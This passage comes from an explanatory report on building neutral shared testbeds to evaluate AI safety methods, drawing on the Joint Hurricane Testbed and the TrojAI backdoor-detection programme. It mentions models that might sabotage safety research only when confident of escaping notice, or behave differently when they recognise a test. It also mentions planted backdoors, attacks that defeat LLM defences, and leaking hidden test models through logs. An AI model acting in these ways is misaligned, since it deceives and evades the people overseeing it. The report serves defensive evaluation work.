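# Neutral shared testbeds for evaluating AI safety methods

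## What a shared testbed is and why safety methods need one

A shared testbed is a standing facility, funded by more than one organisation, where one body tests methods from many teams under the same rules. Hurricane forecasters in the United States have used one since the early 2000s to decide which research tools to use in daily forecasting. People who work on AI safety face a similar choice. Developers, governments and auditors rely on techniques meant to make AI systems safer or to reveal that they are unsafe, but the published evidence for a technique often comes from its inventors.

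### Testing a method, evaluating a model

*Safety methods* include safety training, in which a developer adjusts a model until it refuses dangerous requests, and monitors, which watch an AI system while it works. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a monitor that sits between an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) and its tools, and returns a verdict of allow, warn, block or review before each action. Safety methods also include auditing techniques, which are procedures for questioning or inspecting a model to uncover behaviour that does not appear in ordinary use.

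Testing a safety method differs from evaluating a model, although both involve running experiments on models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) evaluated models for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. They put four models from Anthropic and OpenAI into simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI laboratory and looked for sabotage of safety research. They report initial evidence against any such tendency in a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, but concede that they might miss a model that sabotages only when it is highly confident of escaping notice. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, raises a similar concern in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). He says it is very difficult to make sure that results reveal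 much beyond the specific settings of the test.

Souly and colleagues had to more or less assume that their procedure works in order to learn about the four models. They could not also test the procedure, because nobody knows the right answer for those models. *AuditBench* (2026) instead tests auditing techniques on models whose hidden behaviours the researchers already know, so they can tell which techniques find them.

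A *test model* is an AI model that the tester knows either has or lacks a particular fault, so the tester can mark a method's answer right or wrong. Clean models, which lack the fault, matter as much as faulty ones. Suppose a detector of hidden behaviour is run on 50 faulty models and 50 clean ones and flags all 100. It has caught every fault but is useless, because its *false-alarm rate*, the share of clean test models that a method wrongly flags, is 100%.

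### Sponsors, operators, entrants and adopters

*Sponsors* pay for a testbed. The *operator* builds the tests, runs them and reports the results, and owns none of the methods. *Entrants* are teams that submit a method. *Adopters* are organisations that decide, based on the results, whether to use a method in practice. One organisation can hold several of these roles. A large AI developer might help pay for a testbed, enter its own monitor and also be looking for a monitor to use. A testbed therefore needs *neutrality*, which means that no sponsor or entrant can steer what the operator tests, how it scores the methods or what it publishes.

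An adopter's decision may have large consequences. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), on 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities, and wanted the first threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. If the industry adopted such a rule, somebody would have to establish which monitors are reliable. A developer waiting to cross the threshold with its own monitor would be a poor choice, because it would have a stake in the result.

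Testing happens in *rounds*. In each round, entrants submit their methods, and the operator tests them and releases the results. The rounds repeat, usually for several years, because models change, and a detector that worked on last year's models may fail on this year's. In the stricter designs, entrants submit software and the operator runs it on *sequestered data*, which entrants never see.

The rules of a round also have to specify how much access a method has to a test model. With *black-box access*, a method can use only the model's inputs and outputs. With *white-box access*, it can also use the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and the activity inside the model as it runs. An outside auditor with black-box access to a company's model cannot use a detector that needs the weights, however well it scored.

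### How a testbed differs from a benchmark, an audit and a sandbox

A public benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can download and run. Benchmarks are cheap and spread quickly, but the team that built a method can run it on one as often as it likes, adjust the method after each attempt, and publish the best result. A testbed that keeps its test data hidden and limits the number of submissions prevents this, though it needs a permanent staff.

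*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the auditing of leading AI developers as independent verification of their safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors work from deep and secure access to non-public information. Because they are assessing a company, they draw on staff interviews and examine governance records and information security, and much of that has nothing to do with whether a given detector works. Auditors are still likely users of a testbed. The paper sets out four levels of assurance, and at the highest an auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels to be out of reach for now, for technical and organisational reasons. Auditors who want to reach those levels will need tools, and will need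 to know which ones do what their makers claim.

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a firm try out a product under supervision for a limited time, often with some of the usual rules relaxed. The firm learns what the regulator will accept, and the regulator learns about the product. A sandbox has no planted faults for the product to find and does not test rival products on the same material, so it gives an adopter little help in choosing between two methods.

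### When authors test their own methods

*The self-assessment trap*, a 2011 post on the blog Simply Statistics, recalls a series of talks about software that matches short fragments of DNA to a reference genome. Every speaker showed a table that ranked their own program first and an older program, Bowtie, second. The speakers could not all be right about first place, but they had inadvertently agreed about Bowtie, and the blogger concluded that it was the best of the programs.

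The 2011 letter *The self-assessment trap*, by Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, blames publication rules for much of the bias in how researchers assess their own methods. Referees and journals in computational biology require researchers who propose a new method to compare it with its rivals, which forces them to be "judge, jury and executioner". Their own method then comes out best in an unreasonable majority of cases. *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018), a white paper on methods for sorting data into groups, describes the same pressure on researchers. A new method has to beat its competitors on at least some problems to justify its existence, and a paper about one that never does is hard to publish.

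For *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2013), Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster screened the titles of about 5,100 articles published between 2010 and 2012 in seven bioinformatics, statistics and machine learning journals. They kept the papers on supervised classification, the task of assigning cases to known categories. Of these, 55 compared at least two methods on real data. Forty-three of the 55 introduced a new method, and the other 12 only compared existing ones. None of the 43 reported that its new method performed worse. They split roughly evenly between claims that the new method was generally superior, claims that it was equally accurate with some other advantage such as speed, and statements that it performed about as well as the old ones. Of the 12 papers that only compared existing methods, five named no clear winner.

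Boulesteix and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the survey's journals and topic themselves, and that sorting papers by the strength of their claims involved a lot of judgement. A bigger difficulty is that the pattern could have an innocent explanation. New methods should beat old ones if a field is making progress, and the record of 43 to 0 might only mean that authors drop bad ideas before publishing them.

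Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, found a way to separate real progress from researchers' optimism about their own methods. They studied methods for cleaning up the raw data from one type of laboratory chip, which measures a chemical marking of DNA at about 450,000 positions. Suppose a team publishes method B and compares it with an existing method A. Later, another team publishes method C and compares it with both A and B. The later paper then contains a second comparison of A with B, by people who have no stake in either. Buchka and colleagues searched 27 studies for such pairs and counted how often the newer method won, first when the team that introduced it made the comparison and then when others did. Both counts cover the same pairs, so real progress should show up in both.

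| Unit of comparison | Newer method wins when its authors test it | Newer method wins when others test it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole paper | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Single sub-study within a paper | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

A tie counts as half a win, so two methods of equal quality would each score 50%, and the right-hand column does reflect some progress. The figures in the left-hand column are higher by about 30 percentage points for whole papers and 22 for sub-studies, and progress does not explain that gap.

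These figures are rough. The person who extracted the data knew which papers were which and expected to find a bias. Buchka and colleagues did not search the literature systematically, and they counted wins regardless of size. They could not calculate confidence intervals because many of the comparisons depend on one another. They call the study illustrative, which seems right, since the direction of the bias is convincing but the exact percentages are not reliable.

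The gap can arise without fraud. Authors who get a bad result from their own new method suspect a bug and look for it, but they accept a bad result from a competing method without checking. They choose the data sets, often from a field they know well, and keep improving their method on those data until it performs well. They may also try several variants and report the one that did best. Boulesteix and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which ten teams have the same idea and the idea does not work. Eight teams get disappointing results and publish nothing, one gets a good result by luck, and one tunes the method until it wins. Readers see only the two favourable papers. The lucky team has done nothing wrong. Some of the gap that Buchka and colleagues measured could have arisen in the same way, without anyone tuning a method, so appeals to honesty would not eliminate it.

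Boulesteix and colleagues would therefore treat the comparison in a new-method paper as an illustration, and leave the real comparison to other teams. They say a neutral study should have comparing methods as its main purpose, be run by reasonably neutral authors, and choose its criteria, methods and data sets rationally. A testbed whose operator owns no methods more or less automatically meets the first two requirements, provided its funding does not reintroduce bias. The third is harder to meet, and even an impartial operator can design a bad test. According to *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021), there is no concrete guidance on many practical questions, including how to choose data sets and performance measures.

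The figures of 94.7% and 64.3% can't be assumed to hold for detectors of hidden behaviour, but the mechanisms behind them could still apply, because they depend on authors, journals and trial and error, all of which AI research has. Unlike methods for gene data, safety methods may also face people or models that try to get round them. An author who tests their own safety method therefore also has to choose the attackers, and can get that choice wrong. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 published defences for language models, most of which had been nearly perfect in their authors' own tests, and found that none held up against stronger attackers than those authors had used.

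Yang worked alone and reports the monitor's results candidly, but an adopter still cannot learn from the paper how the monitor would do on scenarios that played no part in its development. The monitor gave the right verdict on 95.0% of the 300 scenarios released with it. Four extra rules, which match artificial domains in those scenarios, raise the figure to 97.0%. Yang reports the lower figure as the headline because no real deployment would switch those rules on. On a further 630 scenarios the figure is 96.7%, but Yang had patched the rules by then and does not claim the result as a test on unseen material.

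Safety methods are also more worrying than software for DNA fragments, because a detector that misses a hidden fault produces the same clean report as a good detector examining a safe model. Someone using the detector has no easy way to tell these cases apart until something goes wrong.

### What authors know that an operator may not

Authors know how to use their own method, which gives them a large advantage over any neutral tester. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an experiment on two pairs of methods, one pair for grouping cancer patients by molecular data and the other for finding genes whose activity differs between conditions. The researchers first reproduced each method's published results. Then they swapped the test designs within each pair, so that each method was tested on the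 data, against the rivals and by the criteria that the other method's authors had chosen.

Three of the four methods did worse on another team's study design than on their own authors' design. For example, the gene-activity method SFMEB was scored on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. Its median score never fell below 0.72 on its authors' design but was about 0.65 on the other team's, where every rival beat it in 17 of 24 settings. It clearly beat them all in five of the remaining seven. The change of data sets caused most of the decline in both tasks. Only NEMO held up, and its authors had reused the design of their own earlier comparison study rather than creating a new one to suit the method. This fits the theory, though it is a single case.

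Nießl and colleagues are careful not to read these results as more evidence against authors, because they had to choose settings for methods they had not invented, on data the inventors had never discussed. They cannot rule out that the inventors would have chosen better. They also point to mismatches of purpose. SFMEB's selling point is that it needs no normalisation, a preparatory step that is easy to get wrong, but the other team's design gave it little chance to show this. The same could happen to a safety method. Yang states that *AgentTrust* does not aim to moderate toxic text, so an operator who scored it on toxic text would record a meaningless failure.

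Differences in skill might account for part of what Buchka and colleagues found. The team that developed method B is expert in B but not in A, whereas a later team is probably expert in neither. If so, B is as good as its developers say, but only when they run it. That is little help to most adopters, who will be running the method themselves.

The usual remedy is to involve a method's developers without letting them score the results. Nießl and colleagues cite the DREAM challenges, computational biology contests in which developers submit their methods for an assessment fixed in advance. A testbed can divide the work in the same way. The developer chooses the settings, packages the software and states beforehand what the method is for, and the operator runs it on withheld data and scores the results. Nießl and colleagues also argue that it may be even more important to know how a method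 performs when non-experts use it. An operator could test this by running each method twice, once as the developer configured it and once from the written instructions alone. If the second score is much lower, an adopter would need to hire the developer or choose another method.

### Who tests what in December 2026

Many organisations test AI models, including the British government's AISI, which received another £120 million in the autumn budget, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), and non-profits such as METR, SecureBio and Palisade Research. The non-profits often have little time. NPR reports that SecureBio got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, although under a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Anthropic announced in September that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would have employee-like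 access to the company. The six companies that joined a White House accord that month agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, will permit some independent testing of their models under a declaration called the Paris call; Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit published *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Nearly all of this work evaluates models or companies rather than safety methods.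 No standing testbed for safety methods with several sponsors had come to light by December 2026, though a small or unannounced one may exist. *AuditBench* does test methods, but it is published research with no standing body to run new rounds. The closest precedent is TrojAI, a US government programme that tested detectors of hidden behaviour on models that the entrants never saw.

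## The full cycle from proposal to adoption at the Joint Hurricane Testbed

A much older testbed, for hurricane forecasting, has a fuller record of what happens between a researcher's proposal and a method's daily use. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and ocean agency, founded the Joint Hurricane Testbed in 2001 at the National Hurricane Center in Miami. Forecasters there issue a new forecast every six hours for the path and strength of storms in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. A method that works in a university laboratory may be too slow for that schedule, or may need data the centre does not receive.

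The testbed does not fully match the definition of a shared one. Its founding document names the Navy and NASA alongside NOAA, but only NOAA funded projects in the first ten years, according to *An Operational Assessment of the Joint Hurricane Testbed's First Decade* by Rappaport, Jiing and colleagues. NOAA also gave grants, averaging about $100,000 a year, to the teams whose methods it tested, so the testbed was partly a development programme.

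### From ranked needs to funded projects

Each round begins with the adopters' staff, who review the season that has just ended, identify where the forecasts fell short and write a statement of needs, under terms of reference that NOAA (2002) drew up. The call for proposals then lists these needs in order of priority. For the round that began in 2011, the National Hurricane Center and its Central Pacific counterpart listed 15 needs. They ranked changes in a storm's intensity first, especially sudden strengthening, and tools that would save forecasters time sixth. The military's Joint Typhoon Warning Center ranked the same 15 needs differently. For example, it put predictions of where new storms will form third, while the other two centers put them seventh.

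An AI testbed could copy this step almost unchanged. Developers and auditors would publish a ranked list of the faults they cannot yet detect or prevent, so entrants would know what adopters wanted before building anything. Adopters who disagreed could each publish their own ranking, as the hurricane centres did.

Researchers answer the call with short letters of intent. A steering committee reads them and recommends which teams should write a full proposal. In 2003, according to the National Hurricane Center's *JHT Highlights*, 34 teams sent letters and 24 sent full proposals. NOAA selected 16, one of which withdrew. In the round that began in 2007, 43 letters led to only 10 funded projects.

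The committee has seven seats, according to *The Joint Hurricane Testbed (JHT)* by Knabb, Jiing and colleagues: three for NOAA (hurricane forecasting, hurricane research and model development), two for the Department of Defense (forecasting and research) and two for academics. Members independently score each proposal on six criteria, which cover scientific merit, whether the method is mature enough to test and whether it would run on the centre's systems. The average score, excluding members with a conflict of interest, determines the ranking. NOAA managers have the final say on funding, but they did not change the recommendations in any of the five rounds from 2003 to 2011.

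Committee members cannot receive testbed money while they serve. The rule is sensible, but the field is small, and Rappaport and colleagues consider the testbed lucky that so many experts gave up the chance of a grant to sit on the committee. AI safety is also a fairly small field, and an operator may struggle to find seven reviewers who have no method of their own to enter.

It takes about 15 months to draft the call, review the proposals and pay out the last of the first-year money, and a team that gets its money late can miss the hurricane season. In the same time, an AI developer may replace the models that a detector was designed for. An AI testbed would need to accept methods much faster, at least those that already exist and need no grant.

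### Testing beside the forecasters

Before a project starts, the researchers and the testbed's director agree on a timetable and a measure of success. The forecast centre then assigns each team one or more points of contact, who may be forecasters or technical staff. These contacts tell the researchers what the centre can use and keep the project on schedule. A full-time programmer employed by the testbed helps convert the research code to run on the centre's systems. The researchers write the documentation and train the forecasters.

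The terms of reference divide testing into two stages. In the first, testbed staff adapt the code to the centre's data and check that the method works and looks useful. If the method meets the agreed measure, the centre's director can approve a second stage, in which it runs in real time during the hurricane season on separate computers. These closely mimic the centre's own computers and receive the same live data. This protects the official forecasts from faulty code and lets outside researchers work on the test computers without access to the real system.

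Forecasters try the method during their shifts, when they have time. They might find that the output takes too long to read, or that it arrives after they have made up their minds. Researchers can then change the method, often within the same season. Most projects last two years and so get a second season. Few are stopped by the review at the end of the first year. In the first five rounds, only three of the 62 projects failed to get second-year funding.

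This arrangement improves the methods but makes the test results harder to interpret. If researchers revise a method in September, its results for the season combine two versions. The forecasters who advised on the changes also help evaluate the method, and may favor a tool they helped design. An AI testbed could keep the benefit and avoid much of the problem by separating development from evaluation. Entrants would work with users for some months, then submit a final version for a scored test, with no further changes allowed.

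Users would have a lot of feedback for the entrants. A monitor like Yang's could score very well and still interrupt an AI agent so often that engineers switch it off. An operator would learn this sooner from an engineer who had used the monitor for a month than from a table of error rates.

Pairing takes staff time. Rappaport and colleagues estimate that the National Hurricane Center contributed the equivalent of about 1.5 people a year, from an office of about 45, mostly without extra funding. When a storm threatened, these people went back to forecasting, even if the storm was the year's best opportunity to test something. An AI company's security staff would presumably also leave testing to respond to an incident.

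### Accept, defer or reject

At the end of a project, testbed staff send the centre's director a report based on their own evaluation and on comments from the researchers and the points of contact. Knabb and colleagues list four factors in the director's decision:

- **Benefit:** how much the method should improve forecasts or analyses.
- **Efficiency:** whether forecasters can use it easily in the time they have.
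- **Compatibility:** whether it works with the centre's hardware, software and data.
- **Sustainability:** whether the centre has the resources to run, upgrade and support it.

Accuracy counts only under the first factor, and forecasters can prefer a method that is no more accurate than the one they have. GUNA, a standard guide to a storm's path, was the average of four computer models. If any of the four lost track of the storm, forecasters got no average. A project from the 2003–05 round replaced it with CONU, which drew on five models and needed only two of them. Forecasters switched to CONU, which was about as accurate as GUNA but was available 85% of the time for forecasts five days ahead, compared with 50% for GUNA.

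The director can accept a method, reject it or defer the decision. *Joint Hurricane Testbed* (Hogsett, Zachry and Sippel, 2022) describes what happens next in each case. Technical staff schedule an accepted method for installation, and the researchers behind a rejected one go back to development. After a deferral, the centre continues its evaluation, the researchers revise their work, or both. A deferral has often meant another hurricane season of testing. For example, the director deferred a method called DYMES in 2003 and rejected it the following year.

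The forecast centre alone decides whether to adopt a method, and it may reject one even if the team has done everything it promised. If the centre accepts, the code enters the public domain and the centre takes over its maintenance. Nobody pays the centre to install it. A presentation by the National Hurricane Center (2012) put the work at about half a staff position a year and listed four methods that the centre had accepted but not fully installed. An AI testbed should therefore record whether an adopter is running a method, rather than rely on a letter of acceptance.

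The table gives the first decisions for seven of the nine rounds that had finished by 2022.

| Round | Projects decided | Accepted | Deferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–03 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 2003–05 | 15 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 2005–07 | 15 | 11.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 2007–09 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 2009–11 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 2015–17 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2017–19 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The halves apparently represent projects that the centre accepted only in part. The National Hurricane Center's figures give no outcome for one of the ten projects from 2007–09, and three from 2009–11 were still awaiting a decision. The early rounds had many deferrals and almost no rejections, possibly because directors found it easier to ask for another season than to turn a team down. By March 2022 the testbed had funded 98 projects, of which directors had accepted 63 and rejected 31. Three were still running and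 one remained deferred.

Hogsett and colleagues rightly call this a high success rate, at 66% of completed projects. But the committee had already removed most of the weaker ideas, and the teams had spent up to two years fitting their methods to the centre's wishes. An AI testbed that accepted any detector submitted to it should expect a much lower rate, and that would not make it a worse testbed.

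### How forecasters graded the projects

A method can be accepted and still not help. In June and July 2010, Rappaport and colleagues asked the centre's forecasters to grade the 50 projects from the first four rounds. Forecasters were to give a 3 for a transformational advance, a 2 for a significant advance, a 1 for a minor benefit, and a 0 if managers had rejected the project or it had brought no net benefit. Twelve current and former forecasters replied.

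The forecasters gave the testbed as a whole an average score of 2.2, but the average project scored only 0.9. The 35 projects that managers had accepted averaged 1.3, not far above a minor benefit, and the 15 they had not accepted pulled the overall average down. The best project scored 2.2, and the worst accepted one scored 0.3. The forecasters seem to have valued the testbed for a few very good projects. If AI safety methods follow the same pattern, a sponsor who paid for only three or four projects could easily end up with nothing important.

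The grades came from forecasters, who were the testbed's main customers. Their employer hosted the testbed, and they had worked alongside the research teams. Everyone who reported the survey had also played a significant role in the testbed, and Jiing had been its only director. These ties could have inflated the overall grade. The low marks for individual projects are easier to believe, since the forecasters had no obvious reason to underrate work they had helped with. The survey also cannot show how much the testbed improved the forecasts. The centre's errors in predicting storm paths fell considerably over the decade, but better weather models from elsewhere would have reduced them anyway.

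The top-scoring project contained both a success and a failure. John Knaff and Mark DeMaria ran it from 2003 to 2005 to calculate the chance of strong winds at any given place. For each official forecast, their program generates 1,000 possible versions of the storm, using the errors in the centre's forecasts over the previous five years. The probability for a town is the share of versions that bring strong winds there. On 1 September 2010, as Hurricane Earl moved north, the centre's table gave Nantucket a 74% chance of tropical-storm winds within five days and an 18% chance of hurricane-force winds. These probabilities were the testbed's only new public products in its first decade.

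Knaff and DeMaria also tried to improve SHIPS, a statistical model that predicts a storm's intensity. They planned to add satellite and aircraft data, to use a neural network, or both. They did not improve the model during the project, although satellite data later became part of it. This failure did not lower the project's score, because the survey's instructions were to grade a project by its best component. Knaff, DeMaria and a colleague returned to SHIPS in the next round with more success. For instance, changing how the model handles small islands improved its forecasts by 3 to 7%.

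Testbed operators should score each component of a safety method separately. For example, an auditing tool might find planted backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) but miss deliberate underperformance. An adopter who sees only the better score might rely on the tool to detect both.

### Passing a test on past storms first

In the testbed, forecasters often worked with an experimental method before anyone knew how good it was. NOAA tried testing models first in a separate programme, the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Project (HFIP). Its Stream 1 covered yearly upgrades to the official weather models, and Stream 2 covered work that would take several years. From 2010 to 2014, HFIP also had Stream 1.5, which gave forecasters early access to promising experimental models. Brown, Nance and colleagues (2023) explain in *User-Responsive Diagnostic Forecast Evaluation Approaches*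 that an untested model can waste a forecaster's time and even make the official forecast worse. A model therefore had to do well on past storms before forecasters saw its live forecasts.

The work took most of a year. In late autumn the organisers chose the past storms for the test, usually from the three previous seasons. Each team ran its model on them and submitted the results by April. Evaluators at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) then compared each model with the three best official models of the previous year. The National Hurricane Center chose models for the live trial around the end of May, and the trial ran from August to October. *2012 Stream 1.5 Activities* (Nance, Brown and colleagues, 2012) reports that the test for the 2012 trial covered 640 cases in the Atlantic and 387 in the eastern North Pacific.

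The rules discouraged teams from picking storms that suited their models. The HFIP (2012) test plan covered every storm from August to October of the three years. Teams could run fewer, but according to Brown and colleagues the organisers strongly advised against it and warned that a model with a smaller sample would probably need a larger improvement. Teams could also add storms from other months, but these would count only if the team ran its model on every storm from all three seasons.

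The centre did not select models solely on whether they met a numerical target (for storm paths, errors 3 to 4% below those of the best official models). Brown and colleagues describe two models for predicting intensity, E1 and E2. E1 clearly beat one of the three official models and beat another at some forecast lengths, but it had no significant advantage over the third. The centre selected it anyway, because it was rarely the worst of the four and its large errors were no worse than usual. E2's average error was 18% lower than one official model's for forecasts three days ahead, and at several forecast lengths it was the best of the four more often than chance would predict. But it was also frequently the worst, and some of its errors were larger than any the official models produced, so the centre turned it down.

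An adopter of safety methods may need to reason the same way. A detector with slightly better average performance than its rivals would be a bad choice if it occasionally passed a badly compromised model that all the others flagged.

In its five years, the centre selected between about 40% and 90% of the candidates. Nance and colleagues found that the models chosen for 2012 performed about the same in the live season as on past storms, or worse, apart from some improvements at individual forecast lengths. Cangialosi and Franklin (2013), in *2012 National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, call the live performance "generally poor", with two exceptions. One model was competitive with the best at predicting storm paths, and another predicted intensity better than much of the existing guidance.

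Nance and colleagues wonder whether the storms of 2012 were different. Two other explanations are also plausible. When a centre picks the models with the best past results, it tends to pick some that were lucky, and luck does not last into the next season. The teams also ran the models themselves on storms whose outcomes anyone could look up, so they could have adjusted their models to fit those outcomes, even unintentionally. Three years of real storms and outside evaluators did not prevent this disappointment, so a single good score for an AI safety method deserves some caution, particularly if the entrant has seen the test material.

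### The testbed's successor

NOAA replaced the Joint Hurricane Testbed with the Hurricane and Ocean Testbed under a charter (NOAA, 2022). The new testbed also covers ocean hazards and how people understand and respond to warnings. The forecast centre still makes the final decision, using nearly the same four criteria.

Under the old rules, a method generally needed a testbed grant to enter. The biggest change in the new charter is a second route for projects with outside funding or none, as long as the testbed has the staff to handle them. The organizers of an AI testbed would probably want this route from the start, since companies and well-funded laboratories may need a fair test more than a grant.

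The new testbed has its own laboratory at the National Hurricane Center, where researchers and forecasters can work side by side, and a cloud system that imitates the centre's computers. By January 2024 it was running tests in both, according to *Science and Technology Innovation in the Hurricane and Ocean Testbed (HOT)* (Hogsett, Sippel and colleagues, 2024).

The testbed is only a few years old, but its designers did not plan for AI forecasting models. CIRA's *NSF AI-Ready Testbed for Tropical Cyclones* describes a project at Colorado State University to work out what the testbed would need in order to evaluate them. The National Science Foundation is funding the project, which runs from August 2025 to July 2027. The researchers are inviting AI developers to try their models in the testbed and are writing a multi-tier test procedure.

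### Where AI is harder than weather

Hurricane forecasters soon find out whether they were right, because their forecasts look at most five days ahead. In 2012 the National Hurricane Center issued 444 forecasts for the Atlantic alone, so a method could build up a long record in one season. The official record of each storm involves some judgement, because experts reconstruct and smooth its path afterwards. Cangialosi and Franklin say this can shift a storm's recorded position by 5 to 10 miles, which matters little for a forecast several days ahead. They decline to score forecasts of how far a storm's winds extend, because there are too few measurements to establish the right answer.

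Most AI safety methods have the same problem as those wind forecasts. If a detector clears a commercial model, nothing that happens in the following days will confirm that the model was safe. Running the detector for two years alongside a developer's usual checks would show how many alarms it raises and how much work it creates, but not how many faults it misses. Measuring that requires someone to build test models with known faults.

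Hurricanes also do not adapt to forecasting methods, so a method that predicts storms well this year will probably do so next year, unless the climate or the observing instruments change a great deal. People who attack AI systems do adapt to defences, as the attacks by Nasr and colleagues showed. A capable model might also behave differently if it recognised a test. An AI testbed therefore needs someone to try to defeat the method in every round, a step the hurricane testbed did not have.

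Finally, the hurricane testbed served a few public forecast centres, with one main adopter in Miami. That centre published its needs, lent its staff and decided what to use, and it had no competitors. AI developers compete with each other and would each decide separately what to use, and some may not want to reveal which methods they use or where their models are weak.

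## Blind testing on hidden data in the TrojAI programme

The US government built thousands of test models for TrojAI, a programme to develop methods for finding, and later removing, backdoors in AI models. IARPA's *TrojAI*, the programme's official page, gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians. An attacker could add a backdoor that makes it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The model would work normally on everyone else, so ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor.

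### One sponsor, with separate testers

IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It asked for proposals for TrojAI in May 2019, started the programme in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover more kinds of model and the removal of backdoors. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues published the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, in January 2026.

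TrojAI was not a shared testbed, because it had only one sponsor, IARPA. IARPA contracted four lead organisations to develop detection methods: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International. Four other institutions handled the testing, so the developers did not score their own detectors. The testers were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is the US measurement agency and ran the test servers, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories.

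The final report is less independent than the tests were. Its lead author, Kristopher Reese, managed the programme for IARPA, and the research teams wrote the chapters on their own methods. The testers wrote the chapters on test design and on how the detectors behaved, and these deserve more trust where they disagree with the research teams' chapters.

IARPA had in mind an organisation that buys a finished model from an outside supplier and has to decide whether to trust it. The buyer has the model's weights but not its training data, so detectors in TrojAI had white-box access. They also had to work automatically.

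### One submission, from upload to score

A team registered and named someone at its institution whom NIST could call if the team's software did anything odd. It then packed its detector into a container, a single file that holds a program and all the other software it needs. NIST supplied a working example to copy. The team uploaded the file to Google Drive and shared it with NIST, whose system checked for new files about every ten minutes.

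Before a scored run, the team could send its container to a debugging server, which ran the detector on a few models from the public training set and stopped it after a short time. Any difference between the team's computers and NIST's usually showed up there.

For the scored run, NIST's system copied the container to a virtual machine (a simulated computer, isolated from the rest of the hardware) and switched off its internet connection so that the container could not send the models out or get help from a person. The detector examined each hidden model and returned a probability that it had a backdoor. NIST's system then calculated the scores, posted them on a public leaderboard and sent the logs only to the team. The team could submit again after roughly 12 hours, or longer if the servers were busy.

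An operator who copies this design should restrict what the logs can contain, because a dishonest team could have its software write details of the hidden models into the logs.

Reese and colleagues give two reasons why TrojAI didn't let teams download the test models and send back their answers, though this would have been easier. Researchers could have solved difficult cases by hand, but IARPA wanted automatic tools. They could also have studied the models' inputs and outputs to learn what sort of backdoors the testers had planted.

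Research code tends to need its author's help to run, but in blind testing it had to run unattended on someone else's machine. If a container failed to start, the team had to rebuild it, upload it and wait through at least two ten-minute cycles to find out whether the fix had worked.

For a result to be official, NIST also required the team's container to accept standard commands, including one to retrain the detector on a new set of models. This was extra work for the teams, but it meant other people could use their software after the round ended.

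Results came much faster than in the hurricane testbed, where a researcher might wait a season. The final report gives running times for ICSI's detector in seven rounds. The detector processed all the models in under an hour in six of those rounds and took 34 hours in the other.

### Training, test and holdout sets

In most rounds the testers divided their models into three sets. They published the *training set* with the answers so teams could build and tune their detectors. The *test set* stayed on NIST's servers and determined the leaderboard score. The *holdout set* also stayed there, but teams did not get a score on it after each submission.

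The second hidden set is necessary because scores reveal information about the hidden models. A team that submits every 12 hours gets about 60 scores a month. If it keeps only the changes that raise its score, it will gradually fit its detector to the hidden models without seeing them. That detector should do noticeably worse on the holdout set, which was not used in the tuning.

NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 rounds after an initial "round 0", running from image classifiers in June 2020 to a cybersecurity task in December 2024. The testers built 19,264 models for these rounds, about half of them with backdoors. They left out another 28,235 that were either surplus or not accurate enough. The table shows how the sets changed.

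| Round | Training | Test | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 185 | 180 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | none |
| Large language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | none |
| Backdoor removal in language models, October 2024 | 2 | 21 | none |

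The testers deliberately shrank the training sets, because a detector that has to study 1,000 labelled models is of little use to a buyer who has none. In some later rounds they released only one clean model and one faulty one. The small test sets are harder to justify, because twelve models are too few to tell whether a detector is good or just got lucky, and there was no holdout set to check the scores against.

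### How the scoring went wrong

The testers first scored detectors by cross-entropy. For each model, the penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the detector gave the correct answer, and the score is the average penalty. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores ln 2, or about 0.693. NIST set the pass mark for the first round at half of that, 0.3465.

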